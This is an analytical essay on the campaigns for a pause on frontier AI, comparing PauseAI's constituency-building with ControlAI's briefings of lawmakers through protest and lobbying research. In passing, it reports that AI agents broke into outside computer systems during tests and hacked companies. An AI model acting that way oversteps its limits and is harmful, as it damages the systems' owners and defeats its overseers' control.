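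In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect around a real protest. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on the Friday before the blockade and reached 1,415 of them again from the Monday after it, according to the dataset published by Ozden and Ostarek (2023) in *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) by the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest. James Ozden, who co-wrote the study, described the result to Grist as "a good-cop, bad-cop approach".

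In a sample of 1,415, a rise of 3.3 points is about 47 people. Some of them may have come to support Friends of the Earth for reasons other than the blockade. The United Nations climate summit in Egypt had opened the day before it, and the study had no comparison group that missed the news. The finding is also hard to apply to AI, because Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for half a century and already had the support of half the public. Voters annoyed by a Stop AI blockade have no moderate group that familiar to support instead.

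Other studies are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment with 8,001 French participants, found no benefit to a moderate group. Support for climate policies fell, and more extreme protests reduced it further. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. Articles were friendlier to the moderate group Fridays for Future when Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, had received more coverage in the previous 30 days. Readers of left-leaning outlets were also friendlier, but readers of right-leaning outlets were more hostile. The gains did not last over longer periods.

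That split should worry AI campaigners, because about half of American adults still side with neither party on AI. The campaigns could lose this advantage, as climate activists did long ago, if a disruptive wing pleased one side and angered the other.

Just Stop Oil had some success with the policy it cared about. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) concludes that the group made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and forced politicians to take a public position on them. It did this despite terrible press. The news database Factiva, which sorts articles by subject largely with an algorithm, most often put stories about the group under civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action, and put nearly as many under tennis as under climate change. The protests also didn't turn the public against climate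 policy. It probably helped that the demand was narrow and a government could grant it on its own. A global pause is a much larger demand.

### From the 2023 letters to the calls of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month halt came out on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated xAI, his own AI company. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction followed in May and proposed no policy. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

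Many researchers who study AI's present harms objected to both documents. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that nearly all the critics thought the letters neglected existing problems, and that the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". It also cites a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. A sizeable minority of experts already held this view months before the letters made it respectable to say so, as Kuran's theory requires.

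Governments responded within months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists President Biden's executive order, the summit at Bletchley Park in England, and new government institutes in Britain and the United States to test AI systems. It concludes that a fringe concern became a mainstream priority in under three years, but cautions that concern does not always change policy. None of these governments came close to a pause. Politicians could now safely support testing and reporting, though even this proved reversible. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by worrying about safety, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

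The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went far beyond the institute's 2023 letter by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The organisers relied heavily on prominent signatories to make this position acceptable for politicians to support. Alongside Steve Bannon, they recruited Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly the country's highest-ranking military officer. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, did not sign this one.

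In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training runs. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. But Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

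The September calls resemble a small cascade. A company head who is alone in proposing a slowdown risks losing investors and staff to a rival, but that risk shrinks once rivals agree. The leaders may have been hiding a willingness to go slower, but not their fear of AI, since three of the four had signed the extinction statement three years earlier.

The campaigns probably deserve little credit for the timing. They had been asking for a pause since 2023, and an unchanged demand can't by itself explain why a change came in one particular month. But AI had changed a great deal. That summer, AI agents from several companies had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and models were doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Company leaders see such results before the public does, and Amodei's waiting period deals with the use of models to develop their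 successors.

The campaigns more plausibly influenced what the leaders proposed, though other people were pushing in the same direction. In July, Stop the AI Race marchers asked for a promise to pause if every other laboratory did. The same month, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's title echoes theirs. The similar wording suggests that the leaders were listening to their own staff at least as closely as to people outside their companies.

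Stronger proposals could also have made weaker ones look moderate by contrast. Amodei can present a 60-day wait as the moderate option because other people want an indefinite halt, and campaigners can now ask American politicians to support a proposal as strong as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Whether this contrast helps Amodei's plan is unknown. One way to find out what the campaigns add would be to compare countries, since new models reach most rich countries at about the same time but campaigns are much stronger in some than in others. If lawmakers in Britain, where ControlAI has briefed many of them, end up supporting stricter measures than lawmakers in similar countries, AI progress alone would not explain the difference.

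### Politicians who have never heard of the risk

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence, the risk of extinction or what it would take to prevent either. In his view, think tanks mistakenly treat their problem as one of persuasion, so they worry about respectability and the Overton window. Before ControlAI began its briefings, many policy experts told Alfour's team that its subjects were too far from what politicians would discuss.

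Those experts seem to have been wrong about the meetings. ControlAI's success rate of about half with British lawmakers is far higher than one would expect if the subject were unthinkable. Thresholds also don't matter for a legislator who has no opinion to hide. She needs somebody to tell her about the problem, and a policy expert who holds off until the Overton window moves may wait for years.

The Overton window, as Lehman describes it, covers what a politician can do and still be re-elected, but signing a statement carries little electoral risk. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably also more open-minded than those who decline. By the time ControlAI's staff met a lawmaker, they could already cite Hinton, the extinction statement and a summit hosted by a British prime minister. Each new signature gives them another name to mention at the next meeting. ControlAI therefore uses prominent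 names to make lawmakers feel permitted to sign, even if its strategist thinks worry about the window is misplaced.

### The case for caution and respectability

People who favour a more careful approach fear that a bold demand can discredit milder ones. Slow Boring's example is the slogan "abolish the police", which spread in 2020 after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd. By its account, the slogan made the whole subject of police reform politically dangerous instead of making moderate reform look reasonable, and Democratic leaders avoided it. Slow Boring argues that people compromise with opponents whose basic case they accept, and have no reason to bargain with someone whose idea they find foolish. On this view, campaigners should focus on showing how a pause would work and how to verify it.

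Another worry is that campaigning could drive away technical talent. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo, who disclosed that he worked at OpenAI at the time, described two deliberately exaggerated futures for the AI safety community. In one, it attracts the best AI researchers and can supply governments with competent staff when the public demands regulation. In the other, it comes to resemble the environmental movement, reaching more people but alienating many of the most capable people in the field. Moral condemnation of developers makes the second future more likely, and a regulator without technical staff would struggle to enforce even a popular law.

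A public movement also can't choose everyone who associates with it. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over a threat that, Transformer reported, supposedly came from a senior member of Stop AI. Reporters found that the suspect in a violent attack the following year had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Both groups had condemned violence after the 2025 threat, and PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation. Opponents can still use such cases to tie peaceful campaigners to violent ones, and Simpson and colleagues note that deliberately linking them could cancel any benefit from a radical flank.

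Advocates of bolder demands answer that moderation has been tried. They point to SB 1047, which was about as mild as a binding safety law could be, and which the industry fought anyway. If companies resist modest rules as hard as strict ones, campaigners gain nothing from them by asking for less. This argument is stronger for companies than for politicians, some of whom voted for SB 1047 and might not have voted for a ban.

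The strongest figure in favor of caution comes from the animal rights experiment, in which radical demands reduced support for a group by about 1.9 points, twice as much as radical tactics did. But the radical demand was to end all human use of animals for food, which would change what most participants ate. A pause on frontier AI would let people keep the AI products they already use, and nearly two thirds of American adults say the technology is developing too fast. The public may not consider a pause extreme, in which case campaigns mainly need to convince politicians that it is safe to support.

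## Building an organised constituency

Even a politician who feels safe calling for a pause may gain nothing by it. PauseAI wants to change that by building a constituency, an organised group of voters whom politicians can see and count, and whom they expect to remember the issue. Majority support in an opinion poll has much less influence on politicians, as American gun politics shows. After a gunman murdered 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted background checks on all gun buyers. Four months later, a bill to extend the checks fell six votes short in the Senate. Members of the National Rifle Association (NRA) called their senators and voted on the issue, while few supporters of the bill did. In *Firepower* (2021), the political scientist Matthew Lacombe attributes the NRA's influence more to its members' readiness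 to act, which it cultivated over decades, than to its money.

### The second meeting in Brussels

Da Rui and Fournes imagine an MEP who believes ControlAI's expert but does nothing. In a second version of the meeting, the expert makes the same case, but the MEP's constituents have been telling her for six months that they care about AI and will remember it at the next election. She can now justify action to her colleagues, and it may win her votes.

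Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares a politician who warns about AI before her colleagues do to a fund manager. A manager who loses money when the whole market falls keeps his clients, but one who loses money alone goes out of business. The politician takes the same kind of risk, and a visible movement means she is not speaking out alone.

Worried voters rarely organise without help. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone will enjoy a benefit whether or not they worked for it, each person has reason to leave the work to others. A small group with a lot at stake organises more easily. Everyone would benefit from avoiding extinction, while a few companies would bear much of the cost of a pause, so Olson's theory predicts that the companies will organise more effectively than the public.

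A reader of the essay offered a counterexample: the American government had recently banned an AI model called Fable, although no visible constituency had asked it to. Fournes replied that another president could reverse such a decision as quickly as it was made. President Trump's revocation of President Biden's executive order supports him. But politicians may also propose measures before voters ask for them. At the Brussels conference where Saskia Bricmont wanted more public support, Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the Act's code of practice to restrict development beyond certain levels of capability, though suggesting this at a conference carries much less political risk than voting for it.

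### Five conditions for a pause

Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause requires five conditions, and say that PauseAI can help to supply three of them.

| Condition | Who would supply it |
|---|---|
| A public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing | PauseAI |
| Enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course | Mostly experts and policy organisations |
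| Enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive | PauseAI |
| A technical and legal framework ready to put into effect | Mostly experts and policy organisations |
| The capacity to turn a triggering event into political action | PauseAI |

The claim about major powers is the hardest to believe. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach. One reader called this the main reason for not donating, and guessed that campaigning in the United States was three times as likely to lead to a treaty as campaigning in Australia. Volunteers replied that smaller countries on good terms with both powers can press them to negotiate.

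Efforts to win a public mandate and elite agreement can also conflict. According to Fournes, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, deliberately keeps some distance from PauseAI to protect his position in the middle ground. A reader noticed that the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had drawn far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes attributed this partly to money, since the institute spent $17 million in 2024, but agreed that advocacy may have lower status than research.

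### What makes a crowd count

Charles Tilly, a sociologist and historian of protest, thought movements impress the authorities by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Demonstrators show worthiness by behaving soberly or bringing clergy, and unity by wearing the same badge or chanting the same slogan. They show commitment by turning out in bad weather or risking arrest. PauseAI expects its ordinary supporters to supply numbers, unity and commitment, and leaves worthiness mainly to experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person.

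Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested this theory on elected Belgian politicians in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed the politicians versions of a television news report about a demonstration, varying each of Tilly's four qualities. Numbers and unity had the largest effects on how important the politicians considered the issue, which position they took and what they intended to do about it. Intentions are weaker evidence than votes, but few studies of protest have managed to experiment on real politicians.

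AI campaigners may have to accept less unity to attract more people. PauseAI organised its London march of February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already does. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that a former story editor in film and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug to win legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that, at a discussion after the march, people who had come because of present harms converged on the demand for a pause. A participant denied this in a comment beneath their essay, writing that each table listed its worries, someone read out a longer list at the end, and nobody seemed to have changed their mind. PauseAI's speaker on the march had not mentioned extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care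 much less about extinction than about other grievances.

Some readers feared that politicians or companies would take over such a movement. Fournes thinks a precise demand protects it, because supporters who joined to get a pause will notice if someone offers them a licensing scheme that suits the companies. That protection is weaker on a joint march, where many people want something else.

### How people come to take part

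PauseAI's plan for growth comes largely from sociology. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Hahrie Han compared more active and less active local chapters of two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. Some leaders mobilised, asking as many people as possible to do something easy, while others organised, teaching members to take responsibility and recruit more people. The most active chapters did both. In PauseAI's version of this approach, an experienced German volunteer travels to a new city, helps a local leader run a first event and then keeps in touch through monthly calls.

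Doug McAdam studied who takes part in dangerous activism, using applications to Freedom Summer, a 1964 project to register black voters in Mississippi. White supremacists murdered three civil rights workers in the project's first days. More than 700 of the accepted applicants went and more than 200 withdrew. The two groups believed in the cause about equally, but those who went had more friends in the project and more experience of activism. A legal march in London is far less dangerous, so friendship may matter less there.

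According to Damon Centola's theory of complex contagion, people can pick up a piece of news from one acquaintance, but they often want to see several people they know do something demanding or controversial before they do it too. Centola tested this in 2010 by placing 1,528 volunteers in online networks and inviting them to join a health forum. In networks where a person's contacts also knew one another, 54% joined, against 38% where the links were random. Joining a forum takes little effort, so the experiment gives clearer evidence about the effect of repeated contact than about how people take up activism.

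All this research supports patient work among friends and colleagues. PauseAI also wants to reach critical mass within two or three years. By mid-2026 it was receiving about 200 volunteer applications a month, more than it could take on. It asked for about $1 million a year to expand, and said $300,000 would only keep it running.

### Ten thousand lobbyists or a million marchers

PauseAI UK describes two scenarios for using an organised constituency. In the first, a million people march in Westminster after an AI disaster. In the second, 10,000 dedicated volunteers form a disciplined lobby. Every MP has 20 of them as constituents, who write to the MP's office and come to meetings together, and any politician who takes up AI soon receives the group's policy paper. PauseAI UK takes the American sugar lobby as its model for this second scenario. One member of Congress remembered five weeks of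 phone calls from people who made pumps, plugs or boxes for sugar producers and feared for their jobs.

PauseAI's volunteers may fear for their lives, but few have a livelihood that depends on the next vote, so Olson's collective action problem remains. The plan also needs more people than it allows for. Putting 20 volunteers in each of Britain's 650 constituencies would take 13,000 people, or more if they were unevenly spread. About 44,000 people voted in the average constituency in 2024, so 20 volunteers can't decide an election unless it is extremely close. Instead, they have to persuade the MP that many others feel as they do.

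In June 2026, about 20 people were giving PauseAI UK more than three hours a month behind the scenes. Miller, its director, would count anyone who gives five hours, including time on marches, as dedicated. The group can rely on about 100 people to turn up. If that number doubles every seven months, it will reach 10,000 in just under four years.

### Counting the London marches

The seven-month figure comes from the group's own estimate of how fast its protests were growing. If 300 people marched in February 2026, attendance *t* months later should be

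300 × 2^(*t*/7)

which gives about 720 for 21 November, nearly nine months later. PauseAI marched to Downing Street that day, with around 1,000 people according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. That beats the forecast, but a million marchers would still be ten doublings away. At seven months each, they would take nearly six more years.

The counts are too rough to support much of this, and the doubling time depends heavily on which ones are used. PauseAI (2026) put the February march at more than 300, Pull the Plug at 500, and a volunteer quoted in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) at "thousands". A critic of Miller's figures thought PauseAI could claim only about 150 of the marchers. For November, Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds, not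 1,000.

| February | November | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,000 | 3 months |
| 300 | 1,000 | 5 months |
| 500 | 1,000 | 9 months |
| 500 | 600, if "hundreds" meant that | Nearly 3 years |

Miller told the critic that nobody should take seven months as a specific number. He also said that a protest in February 2025 was small because he had been busy, and that attendance always depends on how much work goes into organising. This supports his case for funding, since it suggests that organisers make a difference, but it fits less well with his view that AI progress will be the main cause of growth.

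Growth was also very uneven in 2026. In September, tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a warning about extinction from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes Miller saying that everything had changed in a week. If 20,000 people signed up and every marcher in November was one of them, only one in 20 marched. Han would call this mobilising, and PauseAI UK now has to organise the people who signed up but didn't march.

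### Why a bell curve stops doubling

PauseAI UK assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds form a bell curve, with most people near the average. As AI improves, the evidence passes more people's thresholds. The group expects the number of worried people to grow exponentially if AI capabilities keep doing so.

Growth cannot stay exponential if the thresholds follow a bell curve. The table shows what happens as evidence rises in steps of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely the thresholds are spread.

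| Evidence, compared with the average threshold | Share of people worried | Growth since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations below | 0.003% | |
| 3 below | 0.13% | 43-fold |
| 2 below | 2.3% | 17-fold |
| 1 below | 16% | 7-fold |
| Equal | 50% | 3-fold |
| 1 above | 84% | 1.7-fold |
| 2 above | 98% | 1.2-fold |

Exponential growth would multiply the number of worried people by the same factor at every step, but here the factor shrinks from the beginning. If the evidence accelerates, the number can keep doubling for a while, or grow faster, but the growth then runs out of new people sooner.

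Mild worry about AI is already well along this curve. Nearly two thirds of American adults think AI is developing too fast, so that share cannot double. But the roughly 1,000 people who marched in November are only about 0.0015% of the British population. People may need far stronger evidence to march than to tell a pollster they are worried, in which case the number of marchers could keep growing rapidly for years. Another possibility is that many people are already worried enough to march but know nobody who is going. PauseAI UK leans towards this second explanation when it says that its job is to turn existing concern into action. A curve of how much evidence people need cannot predict how fast that will happen.

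### What protests have changed

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already moving. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and three colleagues studied the rallies that launched the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, across the United States on 15 April 2009. To separate the rallies' effect from that of existing opinion, they compared places where it rained that day with places where rain had been about as likely but did not fall. Dry places had bigger rallies and, afterwards, a stronger local movement. Republicans also won more votes there in 2010, and local members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester brought the Republicans well over one extra vote.

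Rain can affect politics in other ways. Jonathan Mellon has listed almost 200 variables that researchers have linked to the weather, and any of them might distort such a study. The Tea Party also had a party ready to receive its votes and hundreds of thousands of people at its first national rallies. Supporters of a pause can't reward their allies so easily while neither American party is identified with the issue.

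Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. White voters in counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, whose share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points. Press coverage of these protests focused on civil rights, especially when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters began the violence, coverage turned to crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after Martin Luther King's assassination, to estimate that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans, which was probably enough to decide that year's election. PauseAI's strict rule against violence follows from this evidence, but its marches are unlikely to get the attention that civil rights marchers received when they were attacked.

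Recent protests have usually had less effect. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons studied 14 American movements from 2017 to 2022, using surveys and internet searches from before and after large protests. Most protests led people to look up the issue online but hardly changed their opinions. The exception was the protests after the murder of George Floyd. PauseAI could benefit from attention alone, since many people already share its worry, but an ordinary march is unlikely to change people's minds.

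### Calls and letters

Direct contact with legislators has better experimental support. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole worked with a campaign for a Michigan school anti-bullying bill and randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls from constituents. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. No industry with billions at stake was fighting that bill, so calls about an AI pause may have less effect.

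Volunteers in Australia have had some success with very little effort. One Tasmanian got a meeting with an MP by writing a single letter. An MP who has never heard from anyone about AI may well notice the first few letters.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians care less about the quality of the letters they receive than about how many people took the trouble to write. Yet PauseAI's tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute, which brings in more messages but makes each one weaker evidence of commitment. AI weakens that evidence further. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails, some written by students and some by a language model, to more than 7,000 American state legislators. The legislators answered the model's emails almost as often as the students'. Once their offices learn this, they will probably trust email less and give more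 weight to meeting 20 constituents in person.

### The 3.5% figure and its limits

Stop AI hopes to bring 3.5% of the population into active peaceful protest. The number comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. About half of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found that no campaign in the data had failed after drawing 3.5% of the population at its peak. Extinction Rebellion's founders drew on this work, according to The New York Review of Books, although the movements studied had opposed repressive regimes.

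Those campaigns wanted to overthrow a government or win independence, and a large enough crowd can do that by making a country ungovernable. Regulating an industry in a democracy, let alone in several countries at once, is a different task. In the United States, 3.5% of the population would be about 12 million people. Very few campaigns reached that percentage, and those that did were probably popular enough to win anyway. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising, and warns against treating the figure as a law.

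British history gives little reason to expect a single enormous march to change government policy. In February 2003 at least 750,000 people marched in London against war in Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the next month. Organisers said a million people joined a 2019 march demanding a second referendum on leaving the European Union, but Britain left without one. The campaign against the poll tax, a flat local charge introduced in England in 1990, did succeed. Millions of people refused to pay, so the government lost money every month it kept the tax.

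### Whether ordinary voters have any influence

A sceptic might say that organising the public is pointless because governments ignore public opinion. The best-known evidence for this view is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They checked which of 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002 the government adopted. When they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect on whether a policy was adopted.

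Several scholars replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same policies, which makes their influence hard to separate. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, only slightly more often than the middle class.

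Gilens and Page's results are less damaging to PauseAI's theory of change than they look. Gilens and Page measured public opinion through polls, and PauseAI agrees that public opinion is close to useless without organisation. They also found that mass-membership interest groups had real influence of their own, though less than business groups.

### Money on the other side

The AI industry can lobby politicians and also spend money to defeat those who oppose it. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, more than 200 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. Porter lost, and might have lost anyway,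 but other candidates could see that opposing the industry might lose them an election. Da Rui and Fournes's imagined MEP would face the same risk if she ran for office in the United States.

Campaign spending wins fewer votes than politicians tend to fear. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections is zero. Spending has more effect in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. The AI super PACs' poor results in November 2026 fit this pattern, even if a bad year for Republicans explains much of them. Those results should make politicians less afraid of the next spending threat.

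Safety campaigners also have a rich ally in Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want rules for AI. But Anthropic opposes a general pause, so a politician who relies on that money has no reason to go as far as PauseAI wants. An organised constituency would give her some independence from both sets of donors.

Other groups are recruiting from the same public. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026. Its partners included the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. In London, hundreds joined a march on 5 December. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asked for regulation and democratic oversight but did not mention a pause. Existing organisations bring members who already know one another, which McAdam's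 research suggests is valuable. But most of Irreplaceable's partners are on the political left, and PauseAI is trying to stay acceptable to both left and right.

### Protest without a scientific consensus

Critics within the AI safety community accuse PauseAI of copying climate protest without a comparable scientific consensus. Climate protesters can cite decades of research and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A passer-by who sees people blocking a company's door over a danger that scientists dispute may take them for a doomsday cult.

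PauseAI also claimed a consensus in its press release for the February march. Miller said scientists agree that superintelligence could have catastrophic consequences, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50% if companies succeed in building it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, supports Miller's cautious wording better than Russell's figure. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance. Most accepted that the danger was real, but they disagreed about its size and about whether AI should advance more slowly. Opinion may have changed a good deal since then.

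Scientific consensus did not bring climate protesters quick success, and many other movements have not needed it. Campaigners for the vote or for civil rights made moral claims that required no scientist's confirmation. But the case for a pause depends on a prediction about machines that do not yet exist. A politician who would rather not act can find a distinguished researcher who thinks the prediction is wrong, however many of her constituents have written to her.

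## Briefing lawmakers and collecting their public support

PauseAI thinks a briefing changes little unless voters are also pressing the politician to act. ControlAI goes to politicians first under its Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). Its staff began in Britain in December 2024 by writing to lawmakers they had never met. The British campaign has gone furthest, so it offers the best evidence of what lawmakers do after they give their public support.

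### From cold emails to a bill

The most detailed account of that campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Neither is neutral, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They report that about three policy advisers, who began with no contacts in Parliament, had held more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed ControlAI's statement after a meeting.

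ControlAI then encourages its supporters to speak publicly and to raise the matter in Parliament.

| Step | Result in Britain by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cold contact and briefing | More than 160 meetings by May |
| Public statement | 125 signatories by May: about 46 MPs, 47 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures |
| Debate | Two in the House of Lords |
| Amendment | One, with 11 MPs as co-sponsors |
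| Bill | One, without government support |
| Law | None |

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, secured the first Lords debate, held on 8 January 2026, and feared that Britain might have only about five years to act (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, began by thanking ControlAI for its support and asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, transcript of the second debate). Neither debate could change the law, but it is hard to believe that both would have happened that month without the campaign.

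ControlAI has since grown mostly abroad. In March 2026 its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported that staff had briefed 279 lawmakers, and that one employee each in Canada and Germany had doubled the number briefed there to over 100 in two months. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* later reports more than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries, with over 125 supporters in Britain and 30 in Canada.

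In forum comments, Miotti argued that each new supporter makes the next lawmaker a little easier to persuade, and that British signatures help ControlAI gain access to lawmakers in other countries. The conversion rate fits this argument, since it rose from just over one in three in the first three months to about one in two later. The growth in British supporters fits it less well. ControlAI gained about eight a month up to January 2026, when it had just over 110, but only about five a month from then until May. Miotti later put the total above 130. The most receptive lawmakers may have signed first, or the staff may have turned to the harder steps.

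Some of the supporters seem to have needed little persuading. If all 160 meetings were with different politicians who had not yet signed, a conversion rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would then have signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza estimates that constituents' emails account for only five to ten of them. Alfour might see this as evidence that lawmakers only needed somebody to tell them, but it could also mean that signing has few downsides for them.

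### Four criteria for a plan

ControlAI designed the DIP to be strategic, public, scalable and democratic, and it criticises other people's plans for failing on each count.

ControlAI thinks testers such as METR lack a strategic plan, meaning one that would solve the whole problem if it succeeded. But its own policies would depend on tests like theirs. ControlAI wants to prohibit abilities that could lead to superintelligence, such as automated AI research and hacking, and to make companies demonstrate, before running a system, that it will not use them. A regulator could not enforce that rule without good tests, so the testers would be doing an essential part of ControlAI's plan even if their own plan is incomplete.

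The second criterion is openness about the danger. As an example of the opposite, ControlAI cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others. The paper discusses accidents in purely technical terms and leaves out extinction, although Amodei and Christiano discussed it at length in less public settings. Omitting extinction from a technical paper isn't deceptive in itself, but an official who read only papers like this one would not have learned that their authors feared it.

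A plan is scalable if it can make good use of more people and money. ControlAI argues that placing allies in powerful jobs soon stops scaling because there are few such jobs and the allies end up competing for them, whereas campaigners can always find another official or country to approach. That is true of countries, but Britain has only 650 MPs and each can sign once. Campaigners will eventually have to spend any additional money on persuading existing supporters to make harder commitments.

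The last criterion, that a plan should work through democratic institutions, is aimed mainly at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the effective altruism movement, now called Coefficient Giving. According to ControlAI, Open Philanthropy's strategy was to put "responsible" people in charge of AI. It gave OpenAI a grant in return for a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy. It also gave more than $80 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that placed fellows in the US Department of Commerce, and paid to found another organisation that places advisers in congressional offices. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. ControlAI objects that voters had no say in any of this and that nobody told them about the danger.

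OpenAI's history gives some support to the view that insider access gives less influence than it appears to. Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and previously at Open Philanthropy, was on the board when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within five days because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the legal power to remove him but lacked the outside support to keep him out. ControlAI also does much of its persuading in private meetings, but it then asks politicians for a public statement so that other people can learn their positions.

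### What the signatories endorse

The three-paragraph British statement opens by noting that Nobel laureates, scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for the world to treat the risk of extinction as a priority. Signatories then agree that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they urge the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

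The statement does not contain the word "ban", so a lawmaker could sign it believing that licences and safety tests would be enough, and might be surprised to be counted among people who want to stop superintelligence. Its reference to extinction reports other people's views, so signatories do not have to say how likely they think extinction is. When a critic accused ControlAI of conflating extinction with other dangers, Miotti replied that more than 130 lawmakers had publicly supported campaigns that explicitly mention extinction.

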